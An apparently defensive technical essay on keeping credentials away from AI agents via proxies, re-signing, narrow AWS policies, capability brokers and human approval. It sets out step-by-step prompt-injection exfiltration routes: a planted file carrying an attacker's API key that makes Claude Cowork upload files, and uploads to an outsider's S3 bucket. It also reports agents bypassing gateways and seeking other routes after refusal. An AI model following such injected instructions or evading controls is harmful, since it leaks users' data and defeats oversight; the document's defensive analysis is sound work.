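Permission to issue refunds doesn't determine which refunds a payments agent should issue. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between choosing an agent's tools and authorizing each call it makes with them. Its "capability gate" is only the list of tools. This is much weaker than a capability in Hardy's sense, which would identify the specific account the agent may pay.

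Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer limit the available tools, but none checked by default whether the values the model supplied, such as an amount or an account, were authorized. The frameworks can check that an account number has the right type, but a thief's account number would also pass that check.

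To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a LangChain tool that changes the account where a merchant receives payments. In place of a hijacked model, the test used a fixed output that called the tool to change the account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain ran the tool, and a simulated merchant system recorded the change. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program that checks each call against the operator's rules. ScopeGate blocked the call because the rules allowed only `acct_MERCHANT_001`.

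Since the model's output was fixed and the merchant system simulated, the demonstration shows how the framework handles a bad call but not how often a real model would make one. Separate tests of 27 models give a rough indication of how often. When an injected instruction presented a forbidden action as part of the task, 12 cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, and 15 flagship models 19%. The test cases all came from Mellafe Zuvic, and rates varied widely within each group.

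Dantuluri and Sundi independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, also using a scripted agent. They read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and report that neither framework confines a hijacked agent by default.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around its rules. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from an AI attacker that could see why earlier calls had failed, and it allowed all 10 legitimate calls. An earlier version accepted "NaN", the special value for "not a number", as a payment amount because NaN is never greater than the spending limit. Mellafe Zuvic warns that these results don't rule out other ways around the rules. ScopeGate also can't detect a harmful payment that follows the rules, such as an undeserved refund to an approved account.

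Credential isolation wouldn't have changed the demonstration's result. If a proxy had held the payment key, LangChain would have made the same call, the proxy would have added the key, and the payment service would have received an authenticated request to change the account.

### An outsider's key

An attacker may be able to get data out without using the victim's credential. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can normally reach only approved hosts. One of these is `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to function. As Willison reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026), the security company PromptArmor found a way to send a user's files out through that host.

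1. The attacker gets a file into the user's working folder. It contains hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. The agent reads the file and follows the instructions.
3. It uploads other files from the folder to Anthropic's Files API, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy finds `api.anthropic.com` on its list and lets the request through.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's account, where the attacker can download them.

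The user's credentials stayed safe. Anthropic concluded that allowing access to a host also allows everything anyone can do there, including uploading files to other people's accounts.

Overwriting the authentication header would defeat this attack by sending the files to the user's own account, but replacing placeholders would not, because the attacker's key would pass through unchanged.

Docker's proxy overwrites the header for services that it supports directly, but according to Docker's *sbx secret set-custom*, it replaces a placeholder for secrets that users define. The same attack could therefore fail against one service and succeed against another in the same sandbox. Alibaba Cloud lets developers apply both methods to one header. Its proxy replaces placeholders first and then overwrites the header, which removes the attacker's key.

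Anthropic's fix was a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token and rejects any other key. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A rejected request fails visibly and can alert the operator, whereas overwriting the key with the session's token would quietly put copies of the user's files in the user's Anthropic account.

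Re-signing stops the AWS version of this attack, because the proxy discards the signature made with the attacker's key. Varlock also blocks presigned URLs, which an attacker could otherwise supply to have data uploaded to their own storage without a key in the sandbox.

### An outsider's bucket

Overwriting protects against an outsider's key because the key determines whose account receives the files. In S3, however, the address determines who receives them, since the host name can include the bucket name. NVIDIA's example S3 policy covers every customer's buckets in the `us-east-1` region. An attacker could create a bucket named `outsider-drop` in that region and set it to accept uploads from the victim's AWS account.

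1. A hidden instruction tells the agent to upload `customers.csv` to `outsider-drop`.
2. The agent's AWS tool signs the request with the placeholder key and sends it to `outsider-drop.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`.
3. The proxy finds that the host matches the policy and signs the request again with the real key.
4. AWS accepts the signature and checks permissions on both sides. The victim's key must allow the upload, and the bucket's owner must accept it.
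5. If the victim's key may write to any bucket, the upload succeeds.

The proxy's log would contain the name `outsider-drop`, but a reviewer would have to know which buckets belong to the company to notice anything wrong. Varlock's signing options can't limit signing to a particular bucket, and its example rule covers every host under `amazonaws.com`, so that rule would allow this upload too.

The weakness is older than agent sandboxes. A company can connect its private network on AWS directly to S3, and the default policy for that connection allows full access. Claranet (2025) warned that someone inside the network could use the connection to copy data to a bucket in an attacker's account. AWS's *S3 buckets preventing exfiltration* describes how to restrict such a connection to named accounts.

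| What the proxy does | Agent uses an outsider's key | Agent uploads to an outsider's address |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the header | Files go to the user's own account | Files reach the outsider if the user's key permits it |
| Replaces placeholders only | Files reach the outsider | Files reach the outsider if the user's key permits it |
| Signs the request again | AWS sees only the operator's key | Files reach the outsider if the operator's key permits it |
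| Accepts only the session's token | Request fails | Files reach the outsider if the token permits it |

### Is misuse a fault of isolation?

A defender of credential isolation could reply that isolation is meant to stop sandboxed code from reading a key, and that it does so in all these examples. On this view, misuse is a permissions problem, and if the key permits too much, the operator should get a narrower one. An agent with the same key in an environment variable could do at least as much harm and could also leak the key.

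Restricting the key's permissions answers the S3 example well. If the operator's key can write only to the company's own bucket, AWS refuses the upload to `outsider-drop`, whatever the agent has read. The comparison with a readable key is also fair, since isolation leaves the attacker fewer options.

Removing every permission from the user's key would not have kept the files from the attacker, who supplied a key with its own permissions. The weakness was in the proxy's rules, and choosing whether the proxy overwrites a header or replaces a placeholder is part of designing isolation.

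Permissions are also too coarse to prevent every misuse. An agent that handles refunds needs a key that can issue them. As Mellafe Zuvic points out, the limits on a Stripe key don't authorize individual transactions, so the same key can issue a refund that the business owes and one that an attacker requested. Removing the refund permission to stop the attacker would also block the refunds that the business owes.

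Isolation can even lead to more misuse if it makes an operator less careful. When Vercel introduced header injection, it wrote that a compromised agent would have "nothing to exfiltrate". That is true of the credentials but not of the data they give access to. One example in the announcement adds a GitHub token to requests for GitHub's hosts and lets the sandbox contact every other host. An attacker could have the agent use the token to download private source code, then send the code anywhere. Tuttle (2026) is more careful in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, also published by Vercel, and warns that isolating code doesn't by itself stop it from sending data out.

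An operator who relied on the earlier statement might give the agent a broader key or drop a human approval step, which would make misuse worse while preventing theft. Kenney and colleagues themselves rate prompt injection and excessive permissions as still the largest risks once a vault is in place, which is a reason to do neither. Under the stricter standard that Dantuluri and Sundi propose, the agent must be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it, even when an attacker controls everything the model writes. An operator can apply this standard before granting a key by asking what an attacker could do with the key through the proxy in a single session.

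## Limiting what an authenticated request may do

A proxy authenticates every request its rules allow, so limiting misuse requires narrow rules and a key with narrow permissions. Suppose an agent that summarizes a company's sales reports needs AWS only to read files whose names begin with `2026/` in the S3 bucket `acme-reports` and to call Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Bedrock. The operator can check the agent's requests in increasing detail.

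| What the operator checks | Rule for this agent | Unwanted request that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Only the bucket's host name and Bedrock's | Delete a report |
| Method and path | Only reads under `/2026/` and calls to one model | Send the model a huge, costly request |
| Format of the body | Only the expected fields, up to a set size | Read a report that has nothing to do with the task |
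| Meaning of the action | Only reports that the user asked about | Several harmless requests that do harm together |
| Human approval | A person approves exceptions, such as an older report | A request that the person misreads |

### Host, method and path

An OpenShell policy can limit the host, method and path together. This one combines the signing settings with rules from NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*:

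```
network_policies:
  reports:
    endpoints:
      - host: acme-reports.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        credential_signing: sigv4
        signing_service: s3
        rules:
          - allow: { method: GET, path: "/2026/**" }
          - allow: { method: HEAD, path: "/2026/**" }
          - allow:
              method: GET
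              path: "/"
              query: { list-type: "2", prefix: "2026/" }
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
  model:
    endpoints:
      - host: bedrock-runtime.us-east-1.amazonaws.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        credential_signing: sigv4:body
        signing_service: bedrock
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: POST
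              path: "/model/us.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1*/invoke"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
```

The host name includes the bucket, so the proxy refuses an upload to an outsider's bucket. Under `/2026/`, the agent may download files (GET) or ask for their size and date (HEAD), as many S3 tools do before a download. It may also list the bucket's files, but only those with the prefix `2026/`. S3 compares prefixes character by character, so without the final slash, the prefix would also match `2026-payroll/`. The asterisk in the Bedrock path allows for tools that encode the colon in the model's full name.

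A missing or permissive setting can undo such a policy. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the proxy doesn't inspect traffic to an endpoint that has no `protocol` setting. If the operator sets `enforcement` to `audit`, the proxy logs forbidden requests but lets them through. Because the list of programs names the Python interpreter, a malicious Python package also passes the check, just as the agent's own script does.

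OpenShell also offers presets, which are shorter to write but can allow more than an operator intends. The `read-only` preset allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS on every path, which would let the agent read the whole bucket. The `read-write` preset leaves out DELETE but doesn't prevent deletions, because S3's request for deleting many files at once uses POST.

### The matching AWS permission

After AWS checks a signature, it checks whether the identity that the key belongs to may perform the requested action. The following policy gives a role roughly the same access as the proxy rule, assuming the company's AWS account number is 111122223333.

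```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadReports",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-reports/2026/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ListReports",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-reports",
      "Condition": { "StringEquals": { "s3:prefix": "2026/" } }
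    },
    {
      "Sid": "UseProfile",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1:111122223333:inference-profile/us.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "UseModelThroughProfile",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "bedrock:InferenceProfileArn": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1:111122223333:inference-profile/us.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0"
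        }
      },
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-*::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoOtherOwners",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": { "s3:ResourceAccount": "111122223333" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

AWS refuses any action that no statement allows, so the role can't write or delete files. The Bedrock statements adapt an example in AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*. The agent calls the model through an inference profile, which lets AWS run the call in any of three US regions, so the policy has to allow the model in all of them. The pattern `us-*` matches every US region, and the condition stops the agent from calling the model in those regions except through the profile.

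The policy is much narrower than the one in AWS's *Prerequisites for running model inference*, which grants 14 Bedrock actions on every resource. That guide lists `bedrock:GetInferenceProfile` as necessary for using a profile, but the other AWS example omits it. An operator can start without this permission and add it if calls fail.

### Who owns the bucket

The last statement in the policy denies all S3 requests to buckets that belong to other accounts. An explicit Deny overrides every Allow, so the restriction still applies if a colleague later gives the role access to more buckets.

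A bucket owner condition is useful even when the proxy rule and the policy both name the bucket, because S3 finds a bucket by its name, and the bucket with that name may belong to the wrong account. AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* describes a developer who forgets to change a bucket name before releasing an application. The application then writes real customer data to a bucket in the developer's test account, and every request succeeds. Someone else may also be able to claim a bucket's name after its owner deletes it.

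AWS can also check bucket ownership on individual requests. The client adds the header `x-amz-expected-bucket-owner` with an account number, and S3 refuses the request if another account owns the bucket. This helps against mistakes like Bea's, but an agent that follows an attacker's instructions can leave the header out. A proxy could prevent this by adding the header itself before it signs the request. S3 ignores the header for a few operations, such as creating a bucket, and the check doesn't cover how the owner has configured the bucket.

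A company that connects its private network directly to S3 can put the condition on that connection. AWS suggests combining two conditions there, one requiring the caller to belong to the company's organization and the other requiring the bucket to belong to a trusted account. Together they block requests that use an outsider's key or go to an outsider's bucket, even if no proxy re-signs them. However, according to AWS's *Bucket policy examples using condition keys*, the condition on bucket owners can break AWS services that depend on buckets owned by AWS.

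### Why limits on both sides help

The proxy rule and the AWS policy describe the same task, but neither is redundant because they fail in different ways. The proxy compares the text of a request with patterns, while AWS works out which action the request would perform on which resource.

| Event | Proxy rule | AWS permission |
|---|---|---|
| Operator allows every bucket's host name by mistake | Lets the request through | Refuses it |
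| Agent adds `?acl` to a file's address to see who has access to the file | Lets it through | Refuses it, because this is a separate action |
| Someone steals the role's credentials from the proxy | Has no effect elsewhere | Limits the thief to the same files and model |
| Colleague gives the role full access to Bedrock | Still allows only one model | Allows every model |
| Agent posts a report on a public website | Refuses the connection | Doesn't apply |
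| Agent uses Bedrock's Converse operation | Refuses it | Allows it |

The last row follows from how AWS groups its permissions. `bedrock:InvokeModel` covers both the InvokeModel and Converse operations, so denying it blocks both, as AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* points out. Allowing Converse does little harm by itself, because both operations reach the same model. But Converse requests have a different format, so a check written for InvokeModel bodies wouldn't work on them.

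The same error can still appear on both sides. If the operator copies the wrong bucket name into both, neither will detect the mistake unless the bucket has a different owner.

### Checking the body with typed actions

For some services, the body of a request determines what it does. GitHub, for example, accepts requests written in the query language GraphQL, which all go to the same address, so a path rule can't distinguish reading a repository from deleting it. OpenShell can parse GraphQL and block operations such as `deleteRepository`, but its rules for ordinary web APIs cover only the method, path and query string.

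*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, April 2026) presents a broker that checks other bodies too. The broker is a trusted program on the agent's machine that holds the secrets and carries out actions for the agent.

1. The agent's process connects to the broker through a local socket. The broker learns from the operating system which process is calling and opens a session for it.
2. The agent requests a capability, such as permission to send POST requests to one path on one host with one stored key.
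3. The broker checks its policy, then grants the capability, refuses it or requires further approval.
4. If it grants the capability, it returns a handle, a reference that works only in that session.
5. The agent uses the handle to submit a request.
6. The broker checks the request, adds the secret, performs the action and records it in a log designed to expose later changes.

The handle resembles a capability in Hardy's sense because it both identifies an action and authorizes it. But the agent chooses which capabilities to request, so a hijacked agent can request a harmful one, which the broker's policy has to block.

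Before each action, the broker checks that the session is active, the handle is valid and unexpired, the agent is within its quota, and the message is new. Each message carries a rising sequence number, a single-use number and a timestamp, so the broker can reject a recorded message that someone sends again. A re-signing proxy, by contrast, may sign an old request as if it were new. The broker's check doesn't stop a hijacked agent from writing a new message with the same harmful content.

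Each type of action has its own fields and checks. For HTTP, the broker checks the request's method, host, path, headers and size. It rejects any Authorization header from the agent and checks the body against a schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types. For the report agent, a schema could allow only a list of messages and a maximum answer length. The schema language that Jin and colleagues use can require this maximum to be a whole number, but can't set an arbitrary limit on it, such as 2,000. Their broker adds a stored credential and doesn't create AWS signatures, so the agent would need a Bedrock API key or a separate signer.

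For SSH, the broker runs the remote command itself. This is stricter than ssh-agent, which signs logins but can't control what happens afterward. The capability specifies the server, the user, how the command must begin, and the maximum number of arguments and bytes of output. The broker also checks the server's key against a stored copy to prevent another server from impersonating it. The paper's example is less strict than this description because it has only a key type, `ssh-ed25519`, where the server's key belongs.

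### What the CapSeal tests establish

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines in which the agent has the secret. They used some prompts designed to make the agent reveal the key, some designed to make it use the key for something forbidden, and others that asked for legitimate work.

| Rate | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 |
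| Forbidden use of the HTTP or SSH credential | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The HTTP leak rate supports the basic case for isolation, since the baselines leaked the key in every run and CapSeal in none. The other security results can't show an improvement, because the baselines didn't leak the SSH key either, and they blocked or avoided every forbidden use. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for forbidden use is 3.7% for all three systems, which is consistent with about 100 runs each without a success.

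It is hard to know why the baselines did so well, because Jin and colleagues barely describe them. The experiment used fixed prompts, scripted test programs and local servers. The prompts may have been too weak to cause misuse, or the servers may have rejected the forbidden requests. CapSeal's checks might well stop attacks that succeed against a system without them, but the experiment included no such attack.

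CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to HTTP requests and 0.208 milliseconds to SSH commands, measured over 500 requests for each protocol. This nearly doubled the HTTP request time because the test server was on the same machine and requests took only 0.160 milliseconds without CapSeal. Over the internet, the difference would be hard to notice. The SSH figure excludes logging in, which is the step that uses the key. CapSeal was also faster than two other checking systems, but Jin and colleagues tested simplified reconstructions of those systems, built from public descriptions.

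### Checking what an action means

A correctly formatted request can still access more than the task requires. If the user asks for a summary of the March report, the proxy and AWS will still let the agent read every other report from 2026. To prevent this, the operator needs a task-specific rule, such as one that allows access only to the files the user selected.

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested a rule of this kind on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo. The paper's gateway checks each tool call on a separate machine, and for these tests it allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models tested. By the benchmark's measure, no attack succeeded against either model even without the gateway,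 so the list reduced task completion with little measurable benefit in this test, though it could have prevented real losses with a weaker model.

The gateway also checks who is asking, which matters when several people share an agent. Each user's software signs every message with that user's own key, and the gateway attributes the agent's calls to the person who sent the latest verified message. If a guest writes that the owner has approved something, the claim has no effect on the guest's permissions. The full design blocked all nine scenarios based on real agent failures, while a version that ignored identity blocked four. Checking identity doesn't help when the owner asks for a summary of a report that contains hidden instructions, because the agent is then working with the owner's permissions.

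The headline result, that no attack reached a tool with the gateway in place, is less informative. Kodathala had given the caller a role that couldn't use the dangerous tools, and acknowledges that the result follows immediately from this. The fifteen models themselves refused between 25% and 100% of the attacks put to them. The test is meant to show that, with the gateway, whether an attack reaches a tool no longer depends on the model.

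A gateway can also limit how often an agent makes requests. AWS permissions don't, so without a gateway limit the report agent could call its one permitted model a million times. It is much harder to recognize a series of calls that are harmless individually but harmful together, and Kodathala doesn't claim to have solved this.

### Why the gateway should hold the secrets

An agent can bypass a gateway if it has another way to act. In Kodathala's tests with two agent systems, the model performed sensitive actions with its built-in shell, file and web tools and never consulted the gateway. Operators can turn these tools off, and Kodathala provides a program that checks whether they are off. Operators can also block every network route except the one through the gateway. Either measure fails if the operator misses a tool or a route.

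The strongest way to stop an agent from bypassing the gateway is to keep the secrets only on the gateway, which adds them to a call after authorizing it. If the report agent then contacts S3 by another route, its request has no valid signature, and S3 refuses to return a private file. Credential isolation makes other limits hard to avoid for any call that needs the gateway's credentials, but it doesn't itself limit what an agent may do.

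This works only for authenticated calls. An agent that bypasses the gateway can still delete local files or upload a report to a website that accepts anonymous posts. By default, the gateway only checks whether a call is allowed, and the agent's own software then makes the call, so that software would need the secret. To keep secrets on the gateway, the operator must turn on the option that makes the gateway forward approved calls itself.

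### Asking a person

Kenney and colleagues recommend human approval for actions such as deletion, money transfers, bulk exports and expensive calls. The report agent doesn't need any of these for its normal work, so a person would only have to decide on exceptions.

OpenShell has an optional feature for handling blocked requests, described in NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*. Suppose the agent wants to compare this year's sales with last year's and requests `/2025/annual.csv`. The proxy refuses and returns the host, method and path that it blocked. The agent proposes a rule for that one file, and a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it. A rejection can include a reason, so that the agent can propose something narrower. The developer approves the rule itself, whatever explanation the agent gives for it. The proposal covers only the proxy, so someone would also have to extend the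 AWS permission.

A developer asked to approve a request may still know too little to decide. According to NVIDIA's *Approve Network Requests*, the approval screen shows the destination, the program and, if available, the method and path. For a model call, this reveals which model the agent wants to use but not what it will send. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises the broader problem that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a request for one file that the agent has already copied a hundred others.

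Frequent approval prompts make people careless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. The study also warns that agents tend to look for another way after a refusal, so a developer who rejects one request may get a different one with the same goal.

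An operator can ask fewer questions by sending only risky requests to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review from May, found that no product had yet adopted this approach. That month, zredlined (2026), an OpenShell developer, submitted a change that comes close to it. A program checks mathematically what a proposed rule would newly permit, approves the rule within about a second if it finds no new problem, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. However, NVIDIA's guide states that the feature never grants access automatically, so operators should test how their own version behaves.

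Approval also fails as a safeguard if the agent can change the action afterwards or describe it misleadingly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes that the approver sign the action's exact effect, using a device that the agent doesn't control and that generates its description from that effect. In tests with language models as approvers, an agent's own justification made them more willing to approve harmful actions, and the generated description largely removed this influence. It is less clear how much the description would help a tired person.

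### Alternatives to a proxy

A proxy is extra software that the operator must run, update and protect. Other arrangements can be simpler, and some protect against threats that a proxy doesn't.

The most basic limit is to give the agent its own account with few permissions. In Google Cloud's system, the operator grants permissions directly to each agent's identity. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, programs don't share these identities by default, and nobody can create long-lived keys for them. A separate account also makes it easier to tell the agent's actions from those of the developer who started it in the service's records. On AWS, the role with the policy above serves the same purpose.

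An account with narrow permissions limits the damage from both misuse and theft of its credentials, wherever they are stored. This may be all the operator needs if the service offers fine enough permissions and little is at stake. It isn't enough if the service's keys always give full access to the account, or if the service can't restrict an action to the right cases, such as allowing only refunds that the business owes.

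Short-lived credentials inside the sandbox are simpler than a proxy when the proxy would break the agent's tools. With them, the agent can sign large uploads, create working presigned URLs and use programs that reject the proxy's certificate. However, code in the sandbox can copy the credentials. On AWS, an operator can reduce this risk by restricting the IP addresses that can use the credentials. A thief on another network then can't use the copy, though code still running in the sandbox can.

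Sender-bound tokens are designed to be useless if copied. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client creates a private and a public key, and the service that issues the token links it to the public key. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the client must then send a proof signed with the private key with every request. The proof covers the method and address but not the body. With mutual TLS, the client instead proves that it has the private key when it opens the encrypted connection. As with SigV4, someone who intercepts one request can't use it to make others.

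DPoP protects tokens that pass through other companies' servers or end up in logs, but it doesn't protect a sandbox that contains the private key. In an example from Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*, the key is in an ordinary file, so code that can read the file can take both the key and the token. The operator can put the key in hardware instead, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes hardware-bound authentication for agents. A hijacked agent could still have the hardware sign its requests, as in Sambrook and Sovio's tests. *AI Identity* also notes that DPoP governs who holds a token and doesn't address which actions the token permits.

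| Arrangement | What a thief gets by copying everything in the sandbox | When it may be the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow account with a permanent key in the sandbox | Its permissions until someone revokes the key | Low stakes and a service with fine permissions |
| Short-lived credentials in the sandbox | Their permissions until they expire | Tools that a proxy would break |
| Bound token with its private key in a file | Its permissions until the token expires | Tokens that pass through untrusted servers |
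| Bound token with its private key in hardware | Nothing usable elsewhere | Services that accept such tokens, where the operator controls the hardware |
| Secret held by a proxy | Nothing usable elsewhere | Many tools or services, or rules that the service can't enforce |

These arrangements work well together. An account with narrow permissions limits what a hijacked agent can do through the proxy, and short-lived credentials limit how long someone who breaks into the proxy can use what they find there. Binding a token to a private key held by the proxy also stops anyone who finds the token in a log or a service's reply from using it, which isolation alone does not do.

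Mutual TLS can also conflict with a proxy that decrypts traffic, because the proxy needs the private key to prove the client's identity to the service. If the key stays in the sandbox, OpenShell's operator has to turn off decryption for that service, so the proxy can't check paths or add secrets.

Most of the report agent's security comes from its narrow role. If the reports aren't very sensitive, an operator could reasonably put one-hour credentials for that role in the sandbox and skip the proxy, because a thief could only read the same reports and call the same model. The operator would still have to block other network destinations to keep the reports from leaking. If the reports are confidential, or if the agent also needs a service that issues only powerful permanent keys, the proxy is worth adding.
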